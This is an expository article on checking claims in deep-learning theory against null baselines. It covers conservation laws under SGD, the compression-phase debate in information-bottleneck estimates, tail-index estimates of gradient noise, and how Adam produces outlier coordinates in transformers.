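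Some combinations may be impossible to interpret. In Xu's comparison of optimizers, for example, plain SGD barely learned, so its reading was weak evidence of what SGD does in a network that trains properly. A factorial design will often contain such runs because it includes combinations that nobody would choose in practice.

### Conservation laws in full-size networks

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) extends this analysis to full-size networks. It starts from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged. In the two-weight network, for example, doubling u and halving v leaves uv unchanged. The gradient has no component in the direction of such a change, and for each of the three symmetries in the table, gradient flow conserves a corresponding quantity.

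| Change that leaves the loss the same | Where it applies | Conserved quantity | Effect of weight decay | Effect of finite steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same number to a group of weights | Weights from one input to all outputs of a softmax layer | Their sum | Shrinks it towards zero | None |
| Multiply a group of weights by the same positive number | Weights just before batch normalisation | Their squared length | Shrinks it | Increases it |
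| Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by it | ReLU units | Difference between the two squared lengths | Shrinks it towards zero | Can raise or lower it |

A softmax layer turns a network's final scores into probabilities, and a ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The gradient ∇L for the weight vector w is at right angles to w, so by Pythagoras's theorem, a finite step along the gradient with learning rate η increases the squared length of w from |w|² to |w|² + η²|∇L|².

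Kunin and colleagues then add the missing parts of real training to the equation for gradient flow:

- Weight decay adds a pull of −λw on the weights w.
- Momentum with coefficient μ speeds up the flow by a factor of 1/(1 − μ). With finite steps, it also adds a term for inertia.
- Minibatch noise adds a random term. Each minibatch's loss has the same symmetries, so this term has no component along them.
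- Finite steps add −(η/2)H∇L, where H is the Hessian. This corrects for the curve that gradient flow would follow while a real step goes straight.

For a ReLU unit, the resulting equation without momentum is

dQ/dt = −2λQ + η(|∇L_in|² − |∇L_out|²),

where Q is the difference in squared lengths, and the last two terms are the squared gradients of the incoming and outgoing weights. In the two-weight network these are g²v² and g²u², so the finite-step term is −ηg²Q. Over a training time of η it changes Q by about −η²g²Q, in agreement with the direct calculation.

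Some networks have no usable conservation law. Tran and colleagues prove that two-layer blocks with GELU or SiLU units, which are smooth alternatives to ReLU, have no quantity that is conserved on every dataset. Blocks with SwiGLU units, which many recent language models use, do have one, and so do attention layers. No theorem rules out drift in the ReLU quantity in a GELU network, so that quantity can't serve as a null baseline there.

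Symmetry in the data can also create a conservation law. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) tests this with a linear model trained on four random points and their rotated copies. Over 150 steps of size 0.015, the drift in the predicted quantity stayed close to the limit of numerical precision. Without the copies, the drift was several orders of magnitude larger. The null baseline and the changed run differ only in their training data, so the difference in drift is easy to interpret.

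### How well the predictions fit

Kunin and colleagues tested their equations on VGG-16, an image network with about 18 million weights, trained on 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. They trained for 100 passes through the data with minibatches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, and tried four strengths of weight decay. In their plots, the predicted curves lie almost on top of the measured ones for all three kinds of conserved quantity.

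This agreement is stronger evidence for some predictions than for others. The formula for the sum of weights, e^(−λt) times its starting value, uses no measurements from later in training. With λ = 0.001 and about 39,000 steps, it predicts that the sum will end at 2% of its starting value. This prediction doesn't depend on the data or the task, so the match is good evidence for the formula.

The other predictions need the squared gradients at every step, and the researchers took these from the minibatches of the run they were predicting. Given those gradients, the match is close to an algebraic identity. In the two-weight network, anyone who knows g at each step can calculate Q exactly without knowing anything about the data. The match still confirms that the network has the expected symmetries and that the code measures the right quantities, but it doesn't show that the theory can predict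 a run in advance.

Using minibatch gradients also combines two of the changes, minibatch noise and finite steps. The squared minibatch gradient includes the noise variance, so the prediction covers their whole joint effect, like the drop of 0.15 in the two-weight network, but does not separate them. The study varies weight decay and momentum in its experiments, but every run has both minibatches and finite steps, so it adds those two changes one at a time only in the mathematics.

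Weight decay and finite steps interact in their effect on weights before batch normalisation. Weight decay alone shrinks the squared length of these weights to zero, and finite steps alone increase it. When both are present, the equations allow the length to settle where the two effects balance.

The other interaction is between momentum and weight decay. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and weight decay λ of 0.005, the sum of weights decayed smoothly at momentum coefficients μ of 0 and 0.9 but oscillated at 0.99. According to the equation, oscillation starts when (1 − μ)² is less than 2ηλ(1 + μ), which can't happen without weight decay. If a researcher added momentum and weight decay one at a time, the oscillation would appear with whichever came second, making that change look responsible.

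### Criticism of the treatment of finite steps

*Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (Miyagawa, 2022) identifies three weaknesses in the analysis by Kunin and colleagues. The analysis includes only the first correction for finite steps, does not estimate the remaining error, and uses gradients from the real run instead of gradients along the path the equation describes. Miyagawa derives corrections of every order and a formula for the leading error. The formula implies that the error is larger when the learning rate is larger and when the loss is steeper and more sharply curved.

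The missing corrections make little difference to the quantities in the VGG-16 plots. Miyagawa measured how fast the sum of weights decays in a small network trained on handwritten digits with full-batch gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01, gradient flow predicts a rate of 0.001 per step. The first correction raises this to 0.0010005, and the measured rate was 0.0010005003. Kunin and colleagues deliberately left this correction out. At the strongest weight decay they used without momentum, this changes the predicted sum by only about 0.02% after 39,000 steps. Their appendix gives exact step-by-step formulas for training without momentum.

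The objection about gradients is more serious because it concerns what we can conclude from the fit. Miyagawa instead simulated the continuous equations separately, with steps of 0.00001. The first correction brought the simulated path closer to the real one at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, but at 0.1 the error became very large. Most of the error arose in the first 100 steps. The simulations used one random seed, ran for up to five million steps and took about a month in total. They used neither minibatches nor momentum, so they don't test the full equation for SGD.

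If each step contributes a drift proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, the total drift should grow as η² for a fixed number of steps, or as η for a fixed training time. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found a drift below 0.003% in ReLU networks trained close to gradient flow. With larger steps, the drift grew as about η^1.16 across a ten-thousand-fold range of learning rates, slightly faster than the linear growth predicted for a fixed training time.

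Gradient descent with large steps often reaches the edge of stability, where the weights oscillate across a valley of the loss instead of settling. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) shows that even the smoothed path through these oscillations can break conservation laws, including in networks as simple as the two-weight example. If g alternates between +1 and −1, its average is zero, but g² is always 1, so Q still shrinks by 1% at every step when η = 0.1. A full-batch run can therefore drift in the same way as a noisy one, so a researcher who sees Q shrink while the average gradient is near zero can't assume that minibatch noise is the cause.

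## Checking whether the estimator invents the effect

Researchers can calculate a conserved quantity such as u² − v² exactly from the weights, but they have to estimate many other quantities, and an estimator can produce a trend that the quantity itself doesn't have. Critics suspected this in the disputes over whether networks discard information about their inputs as they learn and whether minibatch noise has infinite variance.

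### Mutual information and the compression phase

The entropy H(X) of a variable X is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its value. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits. Mutual information measures how much of this uncertainty disappears when another variable T becomes known:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X|T) is the average entropy of X that remains. Mutual information is zero if the variables are independent, and it equals H(X) if T identifies X exactly.

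In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby used mutual information to follow a small network through training. The network had hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units and learned to sort 12-bit strings into two classes. According to a survey by Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, each layer's estimated information about both the class and the input rose quickly at first, then its information about the input fell for most of the remaining training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these stages fitting and compression. They argued that minibatch noise drives compression, which discards irrelevant detail and helps networks do well on new data. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021) still described SGD as working in these two phases.

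The true mutual information in this network can't fall. With its weights fixed, the network is a deterministic function, so it loses information only if two inputs produce exactly the same activations. Its hidden units used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1 without mapping two different numbers to the same value. For almost any choice of weights, all 4,096 inputs therefore produce different activations, even in a layer of three units. A layer's exact activations are then enough to identify the input, so I(X;T) is 12 bits throughout training. For inputs that vary continuously, it is usually infinite, because exact real numbers can carry unlimited detail.

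The estimate changed because the estimator rounded the activations. It divided each unit's range into 30 bins of equal width and treated two inputs as identical if they fell into the same bin for every unit in the layer. Call each combination of bins a cell, and let k(x) be the number of inputs that share a cell with input x, including x itself. The estimated mutual information is then

12 − the average of log₂ k(x).

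| How the 4,096 inputs fall into cells | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Each input has its own cell | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| Two inputs share each cell | 11 bits | 12 bits |
| Half have their own cells and the rest share one | 6.5 bits | 12 bits |
| 512 inputs share each of eight cells | 3 bits | 12 bits |

As the weights grow, tanh units saturate, and their outputs approach −1 or 1. The top bin starts at 0.933, and tanh exceeds that value for any number above 1.68. If a unit receives 3 for one input and 5 for another, its outputs are 0.995 and 0.9999, which fall in the same bin. Once every unit in the three-unit layer is in its top or bottom bin, the inputs occupy at most eight cells and the estimate can't exceed 3 bits, even though the exact activations still distinguish all 4,096 inputs.

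A theorem guarantees this null baseline. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the tanh of a large enough number to 1, so a real network can lose some information. Even so, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, found almost no loss between layers when they calculated the mutual information of 32-bit networks exactly.

### Changing the bins and the activation function

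In 2019 Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with different bin widths and got very different curves for the same network. With bins 0.0001 wide, the estimate stayed near 12 bits for every hidden layer through almost all of training. The network doesn't depend on the bin width, so these differences came from the estimator.

In a 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues had instead changed the network, replacing tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit. They obtained similar accuracy without compression in the hidden layers. Compression appeared only in the last layer, whose units still saturated. They found the same contrast in a network trained on handwritten digits.

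Their other experiments showed that compression can occur without minibatch noise, its supposed cause, and without good generalization, its supposed benefit. Training on the full gradient gave almost the same curves as SGD, and a tanh network trained on only 30% of the data still compressed but performed badly on new examples.

The ReLU result also has a measurement problem. Saxe and colleagues used 100 bins between zero and the largest activation reached during training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activations in a ReLU network could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training. Suppose the overall maximum is 100 and all of a layer's early activations are below 1. They all fall into the lowest bin, so the estimate is zero bits. As the activations grow, they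 spread over more bins and the estimate rises, even if the information in the layer hasn't changed. Fixed bins can therefore hide compression in a ReLU network, just as they can make it appear in a tanh network.

The theorem is less useful here because a ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative number, so it can give different inputs the same output. But processing still can't add information, so a later layer can't contain more information about the class than an earlier one. When Lorenzen and colleagues used 30 bins on a ReLU network, their estimates violated this rule.

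### Adaptive estimators and exact calculations

During the public review of the paper by Saxe and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that its authors "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression, but a later group found it in the same example with a new estimator. Lorenzen and colleagues list 21 studies of the question, of which six observed compression, six did not and nine had mixed results.

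Chelombiev and colleagues made the bins adapt to each layer at each point in training, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. For a second estimator, which adds random noise to the activations before measuring, they scaled the noise to the layer's largest activation. With these changes they found compression for several activation functions that don't saturate at both ends. Whether ReLU networks compressed depended on their starting weights, and the average over 50 networks was nearly flat. Adding a penalty on large weights produced strong compression. Only compression in the last layer correlated with performance on new data.

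Adaptive bins correct for unequal ranges, so this result is good evidence that saturation isn't the only way for activations to crowd together. But the estimate still doesn't measure mutual information. Chelombiev and colleagues note that the true value is infinite for continuous activations and that the estimates depend heavily on the procedure. Adaptive bins also ignore the overall scale of a layer's activations, so they measure crowding relative to that scale.

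Two groups instead changed the network so that the true mutual information could fall. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit during training and use. The noise hides small differences between activations, so the true mutual information depends on the weights. Using an estimator with proven accuracy, they found compression in these networks and traced it to clustering, in which inputs of the same class moved closer together. They then found the same clustering in ordinary networks and showed that the binned estimate tracks it.

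Lorenzen and colleagues made rounding part of the network. Each unit could take only 2⁸ = 256 values during training, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly by counting. Over 50 runs on the original task, the output layer compressed in both the tanh and ReLU networks. The only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network.

Lorenzen and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the original results "were not artifacts of binning". That is true of compression in the last layers of a network that actually rounds its activations, but the original network didn't round them. In a second experiment, with handwritten digits, they saw small compression phases in a ReLU network with a two-unit bottleneck layer, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Networks without the bottleneck exceeded 95%, and their exact mutual information was constant in every layer but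 the last.

Clustering is real, and binned estimates can detect it. But the reported loss of information in the original tanh network is a measurement artifact, because the information stayed constant. Researchers can study clustering without choosing bins by measuring the distances between activations.

### The tail index of gradient noise

The second dispute is about extreme values. In a distribution with a power-law tail, the probability of exceeding a large value x falls as 1/x^α, where α is the tail index. Doubling x divides this probability by eight if α is 3, but only by two if α is 1. A Gaussian (bell curve) has much lighter tails than any power law. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite, so the sample variance keeps growing as more data arrive.

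By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent numbers with finite variance is approximately Gaussian. This is the usual reason for treating minibatch noise as Gaussian. If the variance is infinite, the average can instead approach an α-stable distribution. These distributions have power-law tails for α below 2 and become Gaussian at α = 2.

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, estimated α for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they got 1.1–1.2 for fully connected networks and 1.0–1.1 for convolutional ones. They concluded that the noise was far from Gaussian and found that larger minibatches barely changed the estimate.

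The result appealed to theorists because it offered an explanation of why SGD reaches some solutions rather than others. Under Gaussian noise, the weights must climb out of a valley in the loss, which takes exponentially longer as the valley gets deeper. Under α-stable noise they can jump out, so the time depends mainly on the valley's width. SGD would then leave narrow valleys and stay in wide ones, which many researchers associate with good performance on new data.

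The gradient noise in these experiments cannot literally have infinite variance. A finite training set contains a finite number of minibatches, so the noise has a largest possible value when the weights are fixed. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) also derives finite variance from limits on the input data. A power law might still describe the noise over the range that matters for training, but the evidence for that would have to come from the estimate of α.

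### An estimator that assumes its conclusion

The estimator divides a long list of numbers into blocks of length m and adds up each block. With X for the original numbers and Y for the sums, it calculates

1/α = (average of log|Y| − average of log|X|) / log m.

A sum of 100 independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance is typically 10 times as large as a single number. This gives 1/α = log 10/log 100 = 1/2, so the estimate is α = 2. If the sums are typically 100 times as large, the estimate is α = 1.

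This reasoning assumes the numbers are independent draws from one α-stable distribution. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) calls the assumption strong. If the assumption fails, the formula still gives a value for α, and anything that makes the sums large compared with a typical number will lower that value. Şimşekli and colleagues tested the estimator on 100,000 random numbers at a time and found it accurate, but they drew those numbers from α-stable distributions of equal scale, so the test couldn't show how accurate the estimator is on other data.

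At each measurement, they calculated the noise vector for every minibatch, joined the vectors into a single list, and applied the estimator to it. They chose a block length near the square root of the list's length. For example, a network with a million weights and 100 minibatches gives 100 million numbers in blocks of about 10,000, so each block mixes the noise of thousands of different weights.

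Pooling Gaussian noise from weights with different variances produces heavy tails, even though no single weight's noise has them. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of the weights and 10 for the other half. Kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy the tails are, is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance. The pooled variance is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5. A Gaussian's average fourth power is three times its squared variance, so the pooled average is 3 × (1 + 10,000)/2, or about 15,000. The kurtosis is therefore 15,000/50.5², or about 5.9, compared with 3 for a single Gaussian. Values more than four pooled standard deviations from zero are about 35 times as common as in a Gaussian.

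The same mixture also biases the tail estimator. In blocks of 100 with equal numbers of both kinds of weight, each block's sum has variance 50 × 1 + 50 × 100 = 5,050, and the formula gives α = 1.48. The table shows this and other new calculations, all for purely Gaussian noise.

| Gaussian noise in each block | Estimated α, blocks of 100 | Estimated α, blocks of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal standard deviations | 2.00 | 2.00 |
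| Independent, half with standard deviation 1 and half with 10 | 1.48 | 1.70 |
| Independent, half with standard deviation 1 and half with 1,000 | 0.85 | 1.19 |
| Equal standard deviations, correlation of 0.1 between all pairs | 1.32 | 1.14 |

Longer blocks slowly reduce the error from unequal variances but increase the error from correlation. Some correlation is likely in practice. For a single example, the gradient of a weight is the product of its input activation and an error signal shared by all weights into the same unit. ReLU activations are never negative, so all the non-zero gradients for that unit have the same sign.

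These calculations show that Gaussian noise can produce estimates in the published range. They also offer another explanation for the small effect of batch size. A larger batch shrinks the noise of all weights by the same factor, which leaves their correlations and the ratios of their standard deviations unchanged. The calculations don't establish how much of the published estimates came from pooling, which would depend on the actual variances and correlations.

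### Testing one weight at a time

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, separated the two sources of variation. They froze a small image network called LeNet, calculated its gradient on 5,000 minibatches of 100 examples, and tested the resulting table of numbers in both directions. One test compared all 62,006 weights within a minibatch, and the other followed one weight across minibatches. Only the second describes minibatch noise. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with random weights:

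| Set of numbers tested | Consistent with a power law | Consistent with a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, one minibatch | 81.8% of minibatches | 0.3% of minibatches |
| One weight, all minibatches | 0% of weights | 66.8% of weights |

The heavy tails therefore appear across weights. Xie and colleagues attribute them to the noise having very different variances in different directions. In LeNet, the variance in the k-th strongest direction fell roughly as 1/k^1.3, so the 1,000th direction had about 1/8,000 of the variance of the first.

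"Consistent" here means only that a test failed to reject the distribution at the 5% level. The paper's text states the rule for the Gaussian test backwards, but its table uses the usual one. A third of the weights still failed the Gaussian test, and the pass rate stayed well below 95% even with batches of 1,000. So the noise of many weights is neither Gaussian nor a power law.

Wu and colleagues also tested weights individually and attributed the remaining departures from a Gaussian to small batches. In the fourth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network that Şimşekli and colleagues had also used, almost no weights passed a Gaussian test with batches of 64. With batches of 2,048, 56% passed when they sampled 600 minibatches and 74% when they sampled 200. The central limit theorem predicts this rise with batch size if the noise has finite variance. The pass rate was probably higher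 with 200 minibatches because the smaller sample gave the test less power to detect departures from a Gaussian. The test also counted weights whose noise was always exactly zero as Gaussian, which inflates the percentages.

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) runs a different set of four checks on image networks at the beginning, middle and end of training, and all four point to light tails. One check assumes a power law, so it gives a tail index for any data, but even its estimates range from 5 to 35, far above 2, the limit below which variance is infinite.

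### Heavy-tailed weights without heavy-tailed noise

A separate theory concerns the weights that SGD visits over a long run. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) shows that these can become heavy-tailed even in linear regression on Gaussian data, depending on the step size and batch size. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) gives an example with a single weight W:

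W ← (1 − X²/2)W − XY/2,

where X and Y are new standard Gaussian numbers at every step. The factor 1 − X²/2 usually shrinks W, but when X is 3 it equals −3.5. A few such steps in a row produce a large spike, and over time W follows a power law with an index of about 2.9.

This power law comes from repeated multiplication. It doesn't require gradient noise with infinite variance, and evidence of light-tailed noise at fixed weights doesn't contradict it. A researcher who pools weights or gradients from different times in training could confuse this power law with heavy-tailed gradient noise.

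### Language models in 2026

The claim remains influential. *Open Problem* (2026), which is about whether AdamW works under heavy-tailed noise, calls such noise "ubiquitous" in modern machine learning and cites Şimşekli and colleagues among its evidence. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports results from training a language model with 70 million weights and describes them as consistent with an index of about 1.5.

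The most relevant new evidence comes from individual weights. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) applies the estimator from the 2019 study to a small language model, but it also plots the noise of randomly chosen weights against a Gaussian. The noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian, which unequal variances between weights can't explain. This doesn't show that the variance is infinite, since many distributions with finite variance also have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

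*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids pooling weights by using the length of the whole noise vector, which gives one number per minibatch. It fits an infinite-variance model to these lengths at five fixed checkpoints and compares the data with random draws from the model. The comparison keeps only draws within the same interval as the data, so it provides little evidence about more extreme values. The minibatches contained four examples, too few to expect the central limit theorem to make the noise Gaussian.

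The tests that found light tails used image networks, so they don't settle the question for language models. Neither does the pooled estimator.

### Running the estimator on known answers

Both disputes needed a test on data with a known answer and the same sample size and number of dimensions as the real data. For mutual information, the tanh network provides such a test. A researcher can pass the 4,096 inputs through it at each checkpoint and see whether the estimate stays at 12 bits. To create a loss of known size, the researcher can set one of the 12 digits to zero in every input. The inputs then merge in pairs, and the true value drops to 11 bits. If the estimate falls only from 5 bits to 4.9, the estimator is not measuring the loss.

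For gradient noise, the known data should keep the unequal variances and correlations that caused the trouble. If U₁ to U_N are the noise vectors from N minibatches, the researcher can draw N independent standard Gaussian numbers g₁ to g_N and calculate

Z = (g₁U₁ + … + g_N U_N)/√N.

With the measured vectors held fixed, Z is exactly Gaussian and has the same variances and correlations as the sample. Repeating the draw N times gives a null dataset of the same size, with the weights in the same order. If the estimator gives α = 1.2 for both the real noise and this dataset, that value is not evidence of heavy tails.

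The researcher also needs to know that the estimator would detect heavy tails if they were present. One test is to multiply each Z by an independent random factor with a tail index of 1.4, which gives the data a power-law tail with that index. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* used similar factors to make real gradient noise heavy-tailed during training, though for a different purpose. The weights quickly grew out of control until the team lowered the learning rate and limited the weights' size. Even then, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.5%, compared with 74.4% for ordinary SGD.

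Planted data can also show that a sample is too small to answer the question. The process with a single weight W has a known power law, and *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* simulated it for ten million steps. A standard test still couldn't rule out a lognormal distribution, which has finite variance and no power-law tail. In the 2026 fine-tuning study, one of the two datasets had only 420 minibatches per checkpoint.

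## Separating the optimizer's effect from the network's

Some effects that pass every check on the estimator come from the training algorithm rather than the network. Researchers have tested for this by changing the algorithm. The cause of unusually large activations in transformers is now fairly clear, but researchers still disagree about why language models improve at mathematics when trained on random rewards.

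### Why no coordinate should stand out

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector called the residual stream. Each layer multiplies this vector by a reading matrix, computes something from the result, and uses a writing matrix to add its output back. Suppose an experimenter uses a rotation matrix R to turn every residual vector x into Rx, and also changes each reading matrix W to WRᵀ and each writing matrix V to RV. Each layer then receives WRᵀRx = Wx, as before, so the model's output stays the same even though the stream's coordinates have changed.

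The network's function therefore gives no reason for one coordinate to be special. A feature is a direction in the stream that represents some property of the text, and that direction should be arbitrary. In a stream with d coordinates, the feature's component along each one should be about 1/√d of its length, or about 3% if d is 1,280.

In large transformers, however, Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these large values line up with coordinates at all. They trained a model with 200 million parameters and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates.

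To avoid relying on a threshold, they also calculated the kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged it over many tokens. One way to draw a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescale the result. If all features point in random directions, their sum is also Gaussian across coordinates, so the kurtosis should be 3. A single outlier can raise it far above that. If 1,279 coordinates are standard Gaussian and the last is 20, the average square is 1.31 and the average fourth power is 128, which gives a kurtosis of 128/1.31², or about 74.

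The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to them. The rotated copy is a null baseline because it puts the same activations through the same calculation in arbitrary coordinates. The outliers behind the high kurtosis are therefore not a measurement artifact. A kurtosis of 3 before rotation would have been weaker evidence that the features don't line up with the coordinates, since features whose own strengths follow a Gaussian would give 3 even if they did.

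### Eliminating the suspects

LayerNorm, which rescales the residual vector before it enters a layer, is the only step in a standard transformer's computation that depends on the choice of coordinates. It subtracts the average over coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies it by a single learned number, which works the same way however the coordinates are rotated. The model performed equally well and the outliers remained, so they do not require LayerNorm.

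Rounding was another possible cause of the outliers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a model might therefore benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the finished model, including its weights, its loss changed by much less than it varies between random seeds. The finished model performs about as well without its outliers, although rounding could still have influenced its training.

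To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at each point. Both learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

In the model with the shared rotation, the outliers reappeared after the rotation moved the vectors into the coordinates the layers compute in. With exact arithmetic, this model is the original in different coordinates, so only rounding could have made it train differently. The outliers did not appear in the residual stream's own coordinates, as they should have if rounding the stream's sums had caused them.

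In the model with independent rotations, the layers' inputs had only slightly heavy tails, mainly in early layers. Under SGD, these rotations would make no difference apart from rounding error, because rotating a gradient step and rotating it back gives the same step. That the outliers nearly disappeared therefore suggests that some part of training depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored, and has a large effect only when the layers share those coordinates.

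Adam fits this description because it scales each weight's update separately. Elhage and colleagues considered it the most likely remaining cause, but wrote that they "cannot claim to have conclusively put the blame on Adam". They had ruled out other causes but could have missed one, and they had not trained a model with a different optimizer.

### Changing the optimizer

Adam's step depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, if the gradient is (1, 10), SGD moves the second weight ten times as far as the first, whereas Adam's first step moves both by η. Rotating the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis leaves SGD's step unchanged, but it changes the direction of Adam's step, which is now along that axis only.

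Two researchers later ran the missing experiment on a 12-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam and stayed at about 0 under SGD with momentum. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Matching the loss matters because a model that has barely learned might have no outliers under any optimizer. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making networks easier to compress, cites the same contrast, along with evidence that making Adam less adaptive reduces outliers.

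But Adam and SGD differ in more than their dependence on coordinates. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) isolated this dependence with an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation Q, calculates Adam's running averages and step from the rotated gradient, and multiplies the step by Qᵀ to return to the original coordinates. OrthoAdam is otherwise identical to Adam.

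The table shows their results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. RMSProp is essentially Adam without the running average of the gradient itself. The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
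| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers and kept nearly all of Adam's performance. The contrast between RMSProp and SGD suggests that the outliers come mainly from dividing each weight's update by the size of its gradient, and that momentum adds to them.

The outliers make models hard to compress because a format with few bits per number has to cover the largest values, which leaves little precision for the rest. Kaul and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one in the usual way and the other with OrthoAdam and a modified form of attention. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578 in the usual version but only from 13.3 to 13.6 in the other.

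### Causes that can replace each other

Every run in the optimizer table also used two changes to the architecture. The first was a single learned scale in the normalisation, as in the experiment by Elhage and colleagues. The second was a change to attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. Standard attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to tends to put its weight on the first token. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the formula for these weights, so they can add up to less than 1.

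With the modified attention in place, the kurtosis depended on both the optimizer and the normalisation:

| Normalisation | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 |
| Root mean square, one scale per coordinate | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| Root mean square, single scale | 140.0 | 3.0 |

Starting from Adam and LayerNorm, changing only the optimizer lowers the kurtosis to 188.4, and changing only the normalisation lowers it to 140.0. Changing both lowers it to 3.0. Large outliers remain after either change alone, and this redundancy can make an ablation misleading. Elhage and colleagues showed that outliers can occur without LayerNorm, but their test couldn't show whether LayerNorm contributes when it is present. The published comparison also has no SGD run with a scale for each coordinate, so it doesn't show whether those scales can produce outliers without an adaptive optimizer.

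Attention to the first token also complicates this separation. In longer GPT-2 runs with standard attention, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but that of the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. In a Llama-style model of about the same size, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis of later tokens at about 170, and it fell to 6.9 only when OrthoAdam was combined with modified attention. Kaul and colleagues describe the outliers and the attention to the first token as unrelated, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama-style result.

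The outliers are real, but their cause has been misattributed. They come mainly from the way Adam treats coordinates, and neither the network's function nor its task requires them. The affected features can still be meaningful. *S2D* argues that the main directions in the weights carry meaning and that the optimizer produces only their extreme size.

### Other effects of Adam's coordinates

The same dependence exists inside attention heads. Their scores depend on the query and key weight matrices only through the product of the two, so rotating both matrices together leaves the model's output unchanged. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations. As a null baseline, Singh trained other pairs that differed by a random perturbation of about one part in ten million.

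Under Adam, the rotated pair separated at the first step, with a gap four orders of magnitude larger than the perturbed pair's. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed as close together as the perturbed pair. A rotated pair trained with a version of Adam that divides every update by one shared number also stayed that close. The separation therefore comes from dividing each weight's update by a different number, not from an adaptive step size alone.

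Adam's dependence on coordinates can help training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, although some structured rotations preserve or improve its performance. Since OrthoAdam also uses random rotations, with almost no loss of performance, the size of the drop must depend on the details of the rotation or the training set-up.

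Rotating the data can reverse a comparison between optimizers. Earlier work had found that adaptive methods overcome gradient descent's bias towards overly simple solutions. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) rotates the same data distribution slightly and finds that, for almost all angles, the adaptive method's linear classifier is further from the best possible boundary than gradient descent's. The adaptive method's advantage therefore depended on the data lining up with its coordinates.

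### Reinforcement learning with random rewards

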